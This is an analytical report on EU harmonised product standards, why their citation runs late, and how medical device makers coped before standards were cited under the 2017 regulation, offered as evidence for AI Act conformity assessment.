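# What delayed product safety standards in EU law predict for AI conformity assessment

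## How EU product safety law works

European Union product safety law sets the rules a manufacturer must satisfy before selling a product such as a toy, a lift, a pacemaker or a machine tool in the EU. Most of it follows one design. The EU's legislators, the European Parliament and the Council (where national ministers sit), set broad safety results in law, and standards organisations then write the technical detail for reaching them in documents called harmonised standards. These standards are often unfinished when the law starts to apply. Medical devices are the best-documented case, but machinery and connected devices have also had problems. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies the same design to the AI systems it classes as high-risk, so the record from these older laws is some of the best evidence on how late standards may affect AI.

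### Who does what

Before 1985, EU legislators tried to write the technical detail into law themselves, often in long texts that each covered a single product. Until 1986, every government had to agree to each text. The Court of Justice's 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment made a simpler approach possible. It held that a member state could keep out goods lawfully sold in another member state only to protect something essential, such as public health. EU law therefore needed to harmonise only the rules on those essential matters, since other differences between national rules could not justify a trade barrier.

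The Council (1985) turned this reasoning into a legislative method, the "New Approach", in a resolution of 7 May 1985. Under it, legislation sets only essential requirements, the safety results that a product must achieve. Standards organisations write the technical specifications, which stay voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product built to them meets the essential requirements. The Council adopted this method partly to stop the spread of "excessively technical separate Directives for each product".

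The same resolution limited the method to fields where standards existed or could exist and where legislators could separate essential requirements from manufacturing specifications. The Council saw little sense in using it where protecting the public would mean putting a large number of specifications into the law, so it ranked safety ahead of health as a field to start with. It gave engineering products and building materials as examples of good candidates.

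In 2008 the legislators reworked the method into the New Legislative Framework. Its core is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template that each later product law completes with its own references. A companion act, Regulation 765/2008, covers accreditation (the official vetting of certifiers' competence) and the general principles of the CE marking. The Decision puts no duties directly on manufacturers, and legislators may depart from it where a sector gives them reason to. It lists medical devices among those sectors. Still, the Product Compliance Institute (2025), a specialist information service, counts 30 EU legal acts aligned with the framework.

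Under the template, the legislators express essential requirements "in terms of the results to be achieved". The European Commission, the EU's executive, then sends a standardisation request to one or more of three European standards organisations: CEN (most industries), CENELEC (electrical engineering) and ETSI (telecommunications). Their committees write the harmonised standards. Once a standard is finished and the Commission is satisfied with it, the Commission gives it legal effect by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step called citation.

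Somebody must then show, before the product is sold, that it meets the law, a step called conformity assessment. The Decision gives legislators a range of procedures to choose from, so that they can match the strictness of the assessment to the product's risk. In the least strict procedure, called "internal control", the manufacturer assesses its own product. Stricter procedures involve a notified body, an independent certifier designated by a member state, which may examine the design, test specimens or audit the factory's quality system. The manufacturer remains responsible in every case, because the European Parliament and Council reasoned that the firm that designs and makes a product knows it best.

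### One product, from requirement to shop shelf

A wooden stacking toy for one-year-olds must meet an essential requirement in EU toy safety law that toys for children under three, and their parts, be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. The requirement states the result but gives no measurement. The measurement comes from EN 71-1, the European standard on the mechanical safety of toys, which specifies a small test cylinder. No loose part of the toy may fit entirely inside the cylinder, in any orientation.

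The manufacturer first does its own risk assessment to work out which essential requirements apply to the toy, such as those on small parts, paint chemistry and the finish of the edges. It must do this even if it follows a standard. It then designs the toy, tests it and records the work in a technical file. If the manufacturer has applied cited standards that cover all the relevant requirements, toy law lets it assess the toy itself, without an outside certifier.

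Next the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance. This single document covers every EU product law that applies to the toy. The manufacturer puts the CE marking, a batch number and an address on the toy, and encloses instructions and warnings in the language of the country of sale. The toy can then be sold in every member state without any official having looked at it.

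If the toy comes from outside the EU, the importer must make sure that the manufacturer carried out the assessment and drew up the file. The shop has the lighter duty of checking that the marking and the documents are there. An importer that sells the toy under its own brand takes on all the manufacturer's obligations.

The CE marking is the manufacturer's own statement that a product meets EU requirements. Buyers often read it as official approval, but it does little to show whether an outside body was involved. A notified body's identification number follows the marking only if that body is involved in controlling production. If the body examined only the design, the marking looks the same as that of a self-assessed product.

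National authorities inspect products already on sale, which is called market surveillance. The Council reasoned that because member states could no longer, as a rule, require approval before sale, they had to be free to make spot checks. An inspector can take the stacking toy off the shelf, test it and ask for the technical file. If the toy is dangerous, the authority can order it off the market, whatever marking or certificate it carries.

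Because the system lets most manufacturers vouch for their own products, it depends heavily on later checks, and those checks are under strain. Products now arrive in large numbers through online marketplaces based outside the EU, and BEUC's *Towards the EU Product Act* links that surge to a growing circulation of unsafe, counterfeit or non-compliant goods. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, is campaigning for stricter rules, so this is an advocate's account. But the Commission seems to share the worry. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) describes a draft law with liability for marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement.

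### What the presumption of conformity does

Suppose an inspector doubts that the stacking toy complies with the law. If the manufacturer built it to the cited standard, the presumption of conformity applies, and the authority has to show that the toy fails the requirements the standard covers. If the manufacturer used its own method, such as a computer model of an infant's airway, the toy may be just as safe and legal, but the manufacturer has to prove that it meets the same essential requirements.

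Standards are therefore voluntary in law, but in practice manufacturers have a strong incentive to use them. The European Parliament and Council intended this, writing that the presumption "should enhance recourse" to harmonised standards. Some product laws add a further incentive by making a manufacturer's choice of procedure depend on whether it has applied the standard. A toy manufacturer must go to a notified body if it has not applied cited standards or if there are none to apply. The Council had made this the general pattern in 1985, when it called for an independent body's attestation wherever a manufacturer had not followed a standard, whether because it was innovating or because no standard existed.

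Late standards harm firms largely because a firm with no standard to follow is in the same position as one that chose not to follow a standard. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, reports that businesses without a harmonised standard often face costly third-party assessment and slower access to the market. This does not happen under every law, since some allow self-assessment with or without standards and others require a notified body either way.

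The presumption of conformity covers only the essential requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard normally has an annex showing which requirements each clause is meant to cover. For anything else, the manufacturer needs another solution and its own evidence. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warns in *Presumption of conformity* that even a cited standard may miss something that matters for a particular product. Naming a standard in the declaration without applying it does not earn the presumption. Applying the international text on which a European standard is based does not earn it either, because the Commission cites only the European version.

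An authority can also rebut the presumption. Under the safeguard procedure of 1985, a member state that acts against a dangerous product has to tell the Commission whether the product met no standard and failed the requirements, the manufacturer misapplied the standard, or the standard itself was deficient. If the standard was deficient, the Commission can restrict or withdraw its citation. Anyone may still use the standard, but it then gives a narrower presumption or none.

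### What counts as delay

In this report, delay means the time between the date a law applies and the date standards covering its requirements are cited, and both dates are easy to get wrong.

The application date is the day the law's duties begin to apply, usually years after the law enters into force. Manufacturers and standards committees are supposed to use the interval to prepare. A standard counts as delayed here only if it isn't ready by the application date. One that takes six years is therefore not delayed if the law allows seven, even if the committee missed the deadline in its standardisation request.

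Products built to a harmonised standard gain no presumption of conformity until the Commission has checked the standard and published its reference, even if CEN, CENELEC or ETSI has already adopted and published the standard itself. The Commission may refuse to cite the standard, or cite it with restrictions. According to CEN and CENELEC, the Commission's checks and publication of the reference took 0.9 years on average, falling to 0.7 years in 2026.

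The EU's medical device regulation, for example, applied from 26 May 2021. The European Commission first cited standards under it in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182*, dated 16 July 2021. The delay was about seven weeks for the requirements those standards covered, and it continued for the rest. Delay therefore varies by requirement, and a single figure for a whole law will usually understate it.

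Other problems are often called delayed standards too. A shortage of notified bodies can hold up a product even when every standard for it has been cited, because there are still too few auditors to assess it. Firms also complain when the Commission and its expert groups are slow to publish guidance on how to read a law, but guidance has no legal force of its own, and following it does not give a product a presumption of conformity.

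Postponing the law is the most confusing case because it moves the application date. This shrinks the measured delay even though no standard arrives sooner. In the meantime, the older rules, or no rules, govern the product. A law postponed until its standards were ready would show no delay by this definition, which is a reason to count postponements as well.

The system's designers anticipated that standards might be missing. The Council wanted essential requirements worded so that certifiers could work from them "straight away" without standards, and it let approved national standards carry the presumption of conformity for a transitional period. In 2008 the European Parliament and Council kept the first of these safeguards, asking for requirements that an assessor could apply without a standard, but their model clause on the presumption mentions only harmonised standards. A manufacturer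 facing a gap therefore has only the text of the law to work from, unless the Commission has adopted common specifications, which are its own technical requirements that can stand in for standards. The gap matters more when the law is vague. A competent engineer can test whether a child could swallow a wooden ring, but it is much harder to know what would satisfy the AI Act's requirement that a high-risk system have an "appropriate level of accuracy".

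The European Commission (2025) listed slow standard-setting among the main barriers in the single market, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a planned "European product act" that groups reviews of the New Legislative Framework, market surveillance and standardisation. The Commission made its standardisation proposal in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would set clearer deadlines and allow interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is still being prepared. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted the proposal. Even four years would be longer than the three and a half between the new machinery regulation's entry into force in July 2023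 and its planned application in January 2027.

The AI Act applies nearly all of this framework to high-risk AI systems: essential requirements, harmonised standards with a presumption of conformity, assessment by the provider or a notified body depending on the system, the CE marking and market surveillance. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie today's chatbots and agents. Their providers have duties such as documenting the models and, for the most capable ones, assessing and reducing systemic risks. They do not need a notified body's certificate or a CE marking. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them.

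## Why harmonised standards arrive late

In 2024, a harmonised standard took an average of 6.1 years to go from the Commission's first work on a standardisation request to citation. The new machinery regulation allows three and a half years, so an average standard begun on the day the regulation entered into force would arrive more than two and a half years late.

The 6.1-year figure comes from the Commission's evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, the law that has governed how the Commission orders standards from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI since January 2013. The Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), a slide presentation for national officials, breaks the figure down by step and compares it with estimates for the years before the regulation.

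| Step | Before the regulation | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares and adopts the request | 0.8 to 1 year | 1.7 years |
| Standards organisations accept it | 5 months | 1 month |
| Committees draft the standard | 2.9 to 5 years | 3.1 years |
| Standards organisations submit the finished standard | 5.4 years | 3 months |
| Commission checks and cites it | no figure | 11 months |
| Total | 9.5 to 11.8 years | 6.1 years |

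Most of the improvement came from standards organisations passing finished standards to the Commission sooner. This used to take more than five years on average and now takes about three months. The Commission has become slower at producing requests, and drafting has become faster only if the higher of the two earlier estimates is right.

Standards based on international texts take longer than average. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, a 2026 position paper, rejects an eight-year figure mentioned in a European Parliament committee that March. But according to its own data, drafting these standards takes 4.4 years, which brings the whole process to more than seven years.

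### From request to citation

The Commission first drafts the request, which lists the standards it wants and the legal requirements they should cover. It then consults interested groups, revises the text and puts it to a vote of member state representatives, whose objections can send it back for rewriting. CEN expected one request to cover about 800 standards, according to its *Standardization Request for the Machinery Regulation* (2023), a set of written answers to standards writers. It wanted the list to be as complete as possible from the start, because adding a standard later takes a lot of time and formal work.

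The standards organisations then have a month to accept or refuse. At CEN and CENELEC the technical boards decide, and they can overrule the committee that would do the work. If the organisations refuse, the Commission has nobody else to ask, because the regulation lets it send requests only to the three European organisations. CEN warned that if it refused the machinery request, there would be no way to publish harmonised standards under the new law. Requests also expire, after which the organisations have no legal basis for publishing new harmonised standards, though expiry alone does not invalidate those that the Commission has already accepted for citation.

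Technical committees draft the standards by consensus, so a determined minority can hold up a clause for a long time. National delegations sit on these committees alongside representatives of small firms, consumers and social interests. The committees often start from an international text, because the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Adapting such a text takes longer than writing a new one, probably because international committees write for a world market and have no duty to follow EU law, so the Europeans must negotiate changes with them or add their own.

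Once a committee has a full draft, national standards bodies open it to public comment, usually for about three months. The committee has to deal with the comments, and a major technical change can mean a second round of public comment. National members then hold a formal vote on the final text, which takes about two months. If they reject it, the committee has to try again.

Harmonised standards go through the same enquiry and vote as ordinary European standards, but they must also satisfy consultants whom the Commission hires through a contractor (the consultancy EY in 2023). The consultants check that the draft meets the Commission's request and that its annex correctly matches each clause to an essential requirement. They normally review the draft before the formal vote, while the committee can still change it.

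Some of the faults they look for affect safety directly, such as a clause that deals with only part of a hazard. Others are more formal. For example, a draft may refer to another standard without giving the edition, so a later edition could change what the law accepts without the Commission having looked at it. CEN also reminded its writers that the annex itself may not refer to other standards. A negative assessment sends the draft back to the committee and usually leads to another review.

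After publishing a standard, CEN or CENELEC offers it to the Commission for citation. Until 2025 they did this in quarterly batches, but they now offer each standard as soon as they publish it. The standard has no legal effect until the Commission has finished its own checks. This wait matters to firms. BusinessEurope (2024), the employers' federation, cites a study for the Commission which found that firms use harmonised standards mainly to comply with EU law.

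### James Elliott and the consultants' backlog

The Commission's checks became heavier after the Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *James Elliott* (C-613/14). James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had built a youth centre in Dublin on rock fill containing pyrite, a mineral that can make the ground swell, and the building cracked. The company sued the supplier, arguing that the rock did not meet a European standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard even though a private organisation had written it. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal forms part of EU law.

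Until then, according to Johansen's *When the technical meets the political*, people had regarded these standards as self-regulation beyond the reach of the courts. The judgment left the Commission more exposed, because if a standard is part of EU law, the Commission shares responsibility for its contents by citing it, and opponents have better grounds to challenge a bad citation in court. The Commission responded by controlling standards more strictly before citing them, and from late 2018 it cited them through formal legal decisions instead of simple notices. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) calls the added steps necessary but says they made the process "more burdensome and less efficient".

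DIGITALEUROPE, the technology companies' trade association, blames citation delays on the changes that followed the Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *James Elliott* and on new demands in the Vademecum, the Commission's handbook on standardisation (*A European standardisation system fit for global influence*, 2025). The Vademecum dates from 2015, so the Commission was apparently already tightening its review before the Court gave it a stronger legal reason to do so.

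In 2023 CEN told machinery standards writers that the queue for the consultants came mainly from a gap between consultancy contracts, when the consultants stopped work for several months. One writer complained that two new standards had been stuck for three to four years, with no word on when anyone would assess them. CEN replied that no standard had waited three years for an assessment. Neither side gave figures that would settle the matter. But machinery had only "several" consultants for more than 850 harmonised standards, so a gap between contracts could hold up a lot of work.

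CEN expected to clear the queue in the "reasonable future", and the Commission's average citation time has since fallen a little. But at a hearing in March 2026, a speaker from the industry group BusinessEurope still called slow citation a major issue and said that backlogs were raising costs, according to a summary by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee.

### Public access and the dispute with ISO and IEC

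*James Elliott* also raised the question of whether standards bodies should charge for harmonised standards, since people ought to be able to read the law without paying. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards that supported EU toy and chemicals law. *Is it really all about the money* recounts that the Commission refused in order to protect CEN's copyright, and that the groups relied on *James Elliott* when they challenged the refusal. The General Court, the EU's lower court, sided with the Commission in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), finding an overriding public interest in disclosure.

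The Court did not abolish copyright in standards. *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (Danish Standards, 2024), which gives the standards bodies' response, stresses that the judges declined to follow the Advocate General, the Court's legal adviser, who had proposed excluding harmonised standards from copyright. People can request individual standards under the EU's rules on access to documents and read them on websites run by the national standards bodies or the Commission. By March 2025 the Commission had received around 350 requests covering about 500 standards, according to slides released by the Council of the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the total number of standards at more than 3,600.

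Free access to standards threatens an important source of income for the bodies that publish them. Fortuna (2024), in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding*, described the sale of standards as a lucrative business that the ruling could restrain. ISO and IEC could lose more than the European bodies, because a European version of an ISO standard reproduces the international text. If anyone can read that text for free in Europe, customers elsewhere have less reason to buy it.

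Kommerskollegium reported in 2025 that the Commission had received no ISO- or IEC-based standards for citation since March 2024, the month of the ruling, and attributed this to copyright restrictions. For manufacturers this was worse than an ordinary delay, because even if a committee had published a usable standard, nobody could say when products built to it would gain the presumption of conformity.

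The Official Journal of the European Union's *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (2025) records that ISO and IEC also asked the General Court, in case T-631/24, to annul the Commission's decision of 27 September 2024 to grant access to some of their standards. According to the English notice, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them before disclosing anything and should have considered the effect on international relations. They also argue that it never assessed whether an overriding public interest existed in disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones. If the General Court accepts this last argument, the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment may not cover the international originals. The court appears not to have given judgment in the case by early December 2026.

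The stoppage seems to have eased. *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the Commission has adopted new harmonised standards for medical devices and diagnostics. The symbols standard, which is the European version of an ISO text, covers the symbols manufacturers use on labels. The Commission appears to have cited it in the first half of 2026, so Kommerskollegium's statement probably no longer holds for medical devices. It may still hold in other fields, since one batch of citations is weak evidence of a general settlement. At the March 2026 hearing, BusinessEurope was still arguing that the EU needed to keep the link with ISO standards to avoid splitting the global market.

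A tobacco case may help with funding. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted the authorities to ensure that filter cigarettes met EU emission limits. Laboratories measure these emissions by ISO methods that the EU had never published. On 21 April 2026, in case C-155/24, the Court of Justice ruled that people must have free and effective access to such standards. According to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*, the Court added that the EU must bear the cost because its legislators chose to make the standards binding. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and said that it left copyright protection untouched.

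The ruling concerned ISO standards that a directive refers to by name, so it does not decide the Geneva bodies' case. But it suggests a compromise in which the public reads standards for free and the EU pays. EUbusiness reports that the Commission's October 2026 reform proposal would also create free repositories of standards.

### Where the time goes, and who gets the blame

CEN and CENELEC hold the Commission responsible for about half of the six years. Their main evidence is a comparison with ordinary European standards, which the Commission's consultants do not review. Committees draft ordinary standards in 2.6 years and harmonised standards in 3.1. The gap is much wider for standards based on international texts, where ordinary standards take 2.7 years and harmonised standards take 4.4. CEN and CENELEC conclude that the extra procedures are the main reason harmonised standards take longer.

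This is decent evidence that review adds time, but it doesn't show how much. Harmonised standards deal with safety requirements that have legal consequences, so committees would probably argue about them for longer than about other standards even without consultants. For texts that originate in Europe, the gap is only about six months, so most of the drafting time has nothing to do with review.

The standards bodies have a stronger case on late requests, because requests now take the Commission about twice as long as before 2013. They overstate it slightly when they say that their committees cannot begin drafting until the Commission adopts a request, since in 2023 CEN itself recommended starting early on the new machinery standards. But committees could not publish a harmonised standard under the new regulation without a request, and CEN did not expect that request before the second half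 of 2024. That left at most two and a half years until the regulation applied, less than the average drafting time alone.

In its evaluation, the Commission accepts that procedures, poor coordination and the growing volume of legislation all delay standards, but it also cites "recurrent quality issues" in the drafts. On this view, the consultants send drafts back because the drafts are not good enough. The Commission adds that the three European organisations may have little incentive to work faster, because it cannot take its requests elsewhere. It also finds that they lag behind other standards bodies in using digital tools.

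The Commission is not a neutral judge here, since critics are complaining partly about its own review. The most useful evidence would be a count of how many drafts fail because they leave a hazard uncovered and how many fail on a formality, but the evaluation's summary does not include one. Without it, it is hard to say whether strict review mostly protects the public or mostly wastes time.

A shortage of experts is a less contentious explanation, though nobody seems to have measured its effect. The Commission's evaluation mentions an ageing population of technical experts and the high cost of taking part, which small firms and civil society groups often cannot afford. Smith, a standards writer, also cites limited resources, technical complexity and the difficulty of reaching consensus in a large and varied committee. CEN admitted in 2023 that committees could not realistically revise every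 machinery standard within five or seven years. Most of the harmonised standards now cited are more than five years old, which is consistent with this explanation, although an old standard for a stable product may still be sound.

New technology makes all this harder, because a committee may have no established practice to write down. But it can't fully explain the delays. Smith points out that the revision of the European standard for cement, an old technology, has dragged on for more than a decade.

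No single remedy would bring the average below the three and a half years that the machinery regulation allows. If the consultants added no time and the Commission cited each standard on the day it arrived, a standard written in Europe would still take about 4.7 years. Halving the drafting time instead would bring the average to about 4.5 years. To have standards ready when a law applies, the EU would have to speed up several steps at once, begin work on the request well before the law is final, or leave a longer gap before the law applies.

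## Complying with the medical device rules before standards were cited

The EU adopted the Medical Devices Regulation (2017/745) in April 2017 to replace two directives from the early 1990s. The regulation applied from 26 May 2021, but the Commission had not yet cited any standards under it. The Commission cited the first five that July, and five years after the regulation began to apply, it had cited 51 of the 277 it had requested. Manufacturers still had to get devices certified, and they relied largely on international standards that gave them no presumption of conformity under the new law.

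### The refused request

The European Commission announced in August 2017 that it intended to request the standards. It adopted the request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 15.5.2020 on a standardisation request* (2020), almost three years later. This was eleven days before the regulation's original application date, which the EU had just postponed by a year.

CEN and CENELEC refused the Commission's request on 16 June 2020. According to Medtech Insight's *What Next For Standards As CEN/CENELEC Reject MDR/IVDR Commission Request?*, the timetable now looked untenable even for the most urgent standards.

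The dispute was about how closely standards had to follow EU law. The Commission wanted them to cover only the requirements of the EU regulations and to use the same definitions. *Developments in the standardization request for harmonized standards*, an article published by the British standards body BSI, explains that most European device standards are adopted international texts, whose scope and definitions have to suit regulators in many countries. Some committees had dealt with this by adding a foreword that limited the presumption of conformity to the EU's scope and definitions. CEN and CENELEC still feared that the request would make European and international standards diverge.

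The Commission could not legally cite any standards without an accepted request, so it had to start again. Member states backed a new version on 12 March 2021, according to Medtech Insight's *Medtech Standards Request Advances*, and the Commission adopted it on 14 April. This version let a standard's definitions differ from the regulation's if an annex explained the differences. According to BSI's *Standardization request approved for standards to support regulations for medical devices*, CEN and CENELEC accepted the request on 12 May, two weeks before the regulation began to apply.

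The refusal therefore delayed the work by about eleven months, but most of the standards would have been late anyway. If CEN and CENELEC had accepted the first request, their committees would have had less than a year before the application date, and drafting a harmonised standard takes about three years on average. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 14.4.2021 on a standardisation request* (2021) set 27 May 2024 as the deadline for adopting the standards, three years after the law began to apply.

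Mezher (2021), in *MDR/IVDR*, counted about 201 existing standards to revise and 27 new ones to write. The Commission amended the list in January 2023 and again on 27 May 2024, the day of the deadline. The second amendment moved most deadlines to May 2028. AgencyIQ's *New MDR/IVDR standardization request adds standards, moves deadlines* gives the new total for medical devices as 277, with 226 standards to revise and 51 to write.

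The Commission attributed the extra time to a lack of resources in the committees and delays among the consultants who check drafts. It also cited the EU's extension of the transition for legacy devices to the end of 2028 as a reason to postpone the standards.

### What the Commission cited, and when

The European Commission keeps one list of cited standards for the regulation, Implementing Decision 2021/1182, and amends it whenever it cites more.

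| Published | Added | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2021 | 5 | 5 | Sterilisation |
| 5 January 2022 | 9 | 14 | Quality management, label symbols |
| 17 May 2022 | 2 | 16 | Risk management |
| 5 July 2023 | 1 | 17 | Skin sensitisation tests |
| 8 March 2024 | 8 | 25 | Sterile packaging |
| 9 October 2024 | 1 | 26 | Aseptic processing |
| 9 April 2025 | 6 | 32 | Medical gloves |
| 20 October 2025 | 4 | 36 | Surgical gowns, face masks |
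| 30 January 2026 | 12 | 48 | Clinical investigations, hip and knee implants |
| 7 April 2026 | 3 | 51 | Hearing aids |
| 17 June 2026 | 14 | 65 | Electrical safety, breast implants |

The total is a crude measure of the gap, because a standard for powered ambulance chairs counts as much as one for risk management. The two standards that matter to almost every manufacturer, ISO 13485 on quality management and ISO 14971 on risk management, were cited fairly early. Team-NB's *Summary of references of harmonised European standards published in the Official Journal*, a table from an association of notified bodies, shows that the Commission cited ISO 13485 about seven months after the regulation began to apply and ISO 14971 after nearly a year.

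Makers of particular products often waited much longer. Face masks had no cited standard until *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2078* (2025), and hearing aids had none until *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/760* (2026). The standard for breast implants, the product behind the scandal, was not cited until June 2026.

The Commission has been citing standards faster. It cited 29 in the first half of 2026, compared with 36 in the previous four years and three months. Even at the 2026 rate, citing the remaining 212 would take until about early 2030.

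Some standards also go out of date soon after citation. In January 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) cited the 2020 edition of ISO 14155, the standard for clinical investigations. By July the Commission had drafted *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) …/… of XXX amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), which would replace that edition with a 2026 one and bring the total number of cited standards to 72.

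### Why the old citations did not carry over

The Commission had cited more than 300 standards under the old directives for devices and diagnostics, and many of them hardly needed to change. For example, the international text of ISO 13485 that the Commission cited in 2022 dates from 2016, and manufacturers had been using it for years.

But a citation ties a standard to one law, and the old standards had annexes that matched their clauses to the directives. CEN and CENELEC had to write new annexes, and the Commission then had to check them. The new annexes for ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 appeared in European amendments dated 2021.

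The check mattered because the requirements had changed. The European Commission noted that the new regulation altered the rules on design, labelling, clinical investigations and quality management. The regulation also required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. If the old citations had carried over automatically, a manufacturer could have claimed a presumption of conformity with rules that nobody had compared with the standard.

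In a 2020 decision quoted by AgencyIQ, the Commission wrote that its last list of standards under the main device directive "may not be used to confer presumption of conformity" with the new regulation.

### The "state of the art" as a substitute

The regulation requires manufacturers to keep risks acceptable "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art". Regulators and ISO 14971 both define the state of the art as what people in technology and medicine currently accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. A recent standard is good evidence of accepted practice even if the Commission has not cited it.

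The Commission encouraged this reading in May 2019, when it told a group of national regulators that they should treat the latest editions of standards as state of the art "regardless of the OJ referencing", meaning whether or not the Official Journal listed them.

The regulators on the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents all member states and is chaired by the Commission, gave more guarded advice. Their *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2021), published a month before the regulation applied, accepted that the latest editions of standards normally reflect the state of the art, but warned that following an uncited one does not by itself show compliance. The manufacturer has to add further evidence to its technical file.

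The Medical Device Coordination Group also told notified bodies that they must assess a device against the law and cannot make any standard mandatory. One exception is symbols and colour codes on labels, which must conform to a cited standard where there is one. The Group's revised *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024) added that once the Commission has cited a standard, notified bodies must take it into account where relevant, even if the manufacturer does not claim to follow it.

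The Group also issued guidance on particular requirements, such as the clinical evidence that a device certified under the directives needs under the regulation. Manufacturers and notified bodies can learn from such guidance what to expect of each other, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. In October 2024 the Commission proposed comparing the Group's guidance with the standards in preparation, partly to stop the two sets of experts from duplicating each other's work.

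### An infusion pump with and without a cited standard

Suppose a company applies in June 2021 to certify a new infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. One hazard is free flow, in which gravity can empty the bag into the patient if a nurse takes the tubing out of the pump without clamping it.

The company follows the 2019 edition of ISO 14971. It lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the results with limits it has set. It reduces the risks that exceed those limits, weighs the remaining risks against the pump's benefits, and plans how to collect reports of problems after sale.

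Because the Commission has not yet cited the standard, the company has to show both that it took these steps and that they meet the regulation. The usual way to show that they meet it is a gap analysis, a table that lists each legal requirement beside the clause meant to satisfy it and notes any requirement not fully covered.

The table shows a gap for this pump. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer accept a risk without reducing it further once it falls within the manufacturer's own limit. Say the company tolerates one free-flow accident per million infusions and estimates one per two million. It could stop there under the standard, but the regulation says it must ask whether it can reduce the risk further without making the pump worse for patients. An automatic clamp on the tubing would do this, so the company adds one, tests it and records its reasoning.

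The company must also justify its choice of edition, which means knowing how the 2019 text differs from earlier ones and explaining why it reflects the state of the art. A notified body then reviews the file, as it would for a pump like this even if a standard had been cited. If the assessor finds the gap analysis unconvincing, the company cannot rely on a presumption of conformity and must supply more arguments or tests.

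Now suppose the company applies in June 2022, a month after the Commission cited ISO 14971. The standard's new annex supplies much of the gap analysis and shows where the company must do more. The company still needs the clamp, because citation does not relax the law. But the assessor must presume that the standard's process meets the requirements it covers, so the assessor can concentrate on whether the company followed that process properly.

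Even then the company would have a presumption for only part of the pump. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (European Commission, 2026) cited EN 60601-1, the main standard for protection against electric shock and similar dangers, just over five years after the regulation began to apply. The full list that Casus Consulting, a regulatory consultancy, published that month contains no standard specific to infusion pumps, so the company would still have to provide its own evidence of how accurately the pump delivers a drug.

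### Did the missing citations matter?

One view is that the delay in citing standards mattered little because everybody used the same standards anyway, and the later citations partly support this. When the Commission cited ISO 13485 and ISO 14971, it accepted the international texts that manufacturers already had, along with new European annexes. A company that had followed those texts in 2021 and dealt with the gaps would have had little to redesign in 2022. So for devices with well-established standards, the delay probably did not make the engineering much worse.

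The delay in citing standards made approval harder to predict. BSI's article advised manufacturers to speak to their notified bodies because some did not accept the latest edition of a standard in place of an older one still listed in the Official Journal. Two companies with the same pump and the same file could therefore have faced different demands from different notified bodies.

This evidence is thin because a consultant wrote the article before the regulation applied and didn't say how many notified bodies disagreed. Casus Consulting reports that notified bodies generally expect manufacturers to apply harmonised standards or prove that their alternative is just as safe. Casus sells help with such problems, so it has some reason to stress them. But its account fits the Coordination Group's reminder that notified bodies cannot impose a standard, which suggests that some may have tried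 to.

The Commission's assessment carries more weight because the Commission was partly to blame. *Standardisation state of play* (2024), a set of Commission slides for the Coordination Group, describes the lack of harmonised standards as "one of the most significant problems" in applying the device and diagnostics regulations, especially for manufacturers and notified bodies. Officials would have had little reason to put it so strongly if uncited standards had worked almost as well.

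Neither BSI nor the Commission put a figure on the extra cost. The work consisted of a gap analysis for each uncited standard, another when the standard's edition changed, and more rounds of questions from the notified body. It was probably hardest on small companies, which have fewer specialists to do it. Many manufacturers avoided the problem at first, though, because the transition rules let them keep selling legacy devices under the old directives.

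Citing a standard can also be expensive for manufacturers. In June 2026 the Commission cited a new version of the standard for label symbols, which changes the symbol for a manufacturer's EU representative. Industry representatives persuaded the Commission that relabelling would be slow and costly, so it kept the old version valid for another five years. Manufacturers whose standards were not cited had more to prove but faced fewer forced changes.

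The substitute worked as well as it did because device makers had mature international standards to use, but for some requirements there were none. One was clinical evaluation, in which a manufacturer uses clinical data to show that its device is safe and works. The 2024 amendment to the request asked for a new standard on clinical evaluation, which AgencyIQ considered one of the most important additions, but at that point the standard existed only as a draft. Manufacturers could not do a gap analysis against an unfinished text, so they had to rely on the regulation, the available guidance and the judgement of their notified bodies.

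## How a missing standard removes self-assessment in machinery and connected devices

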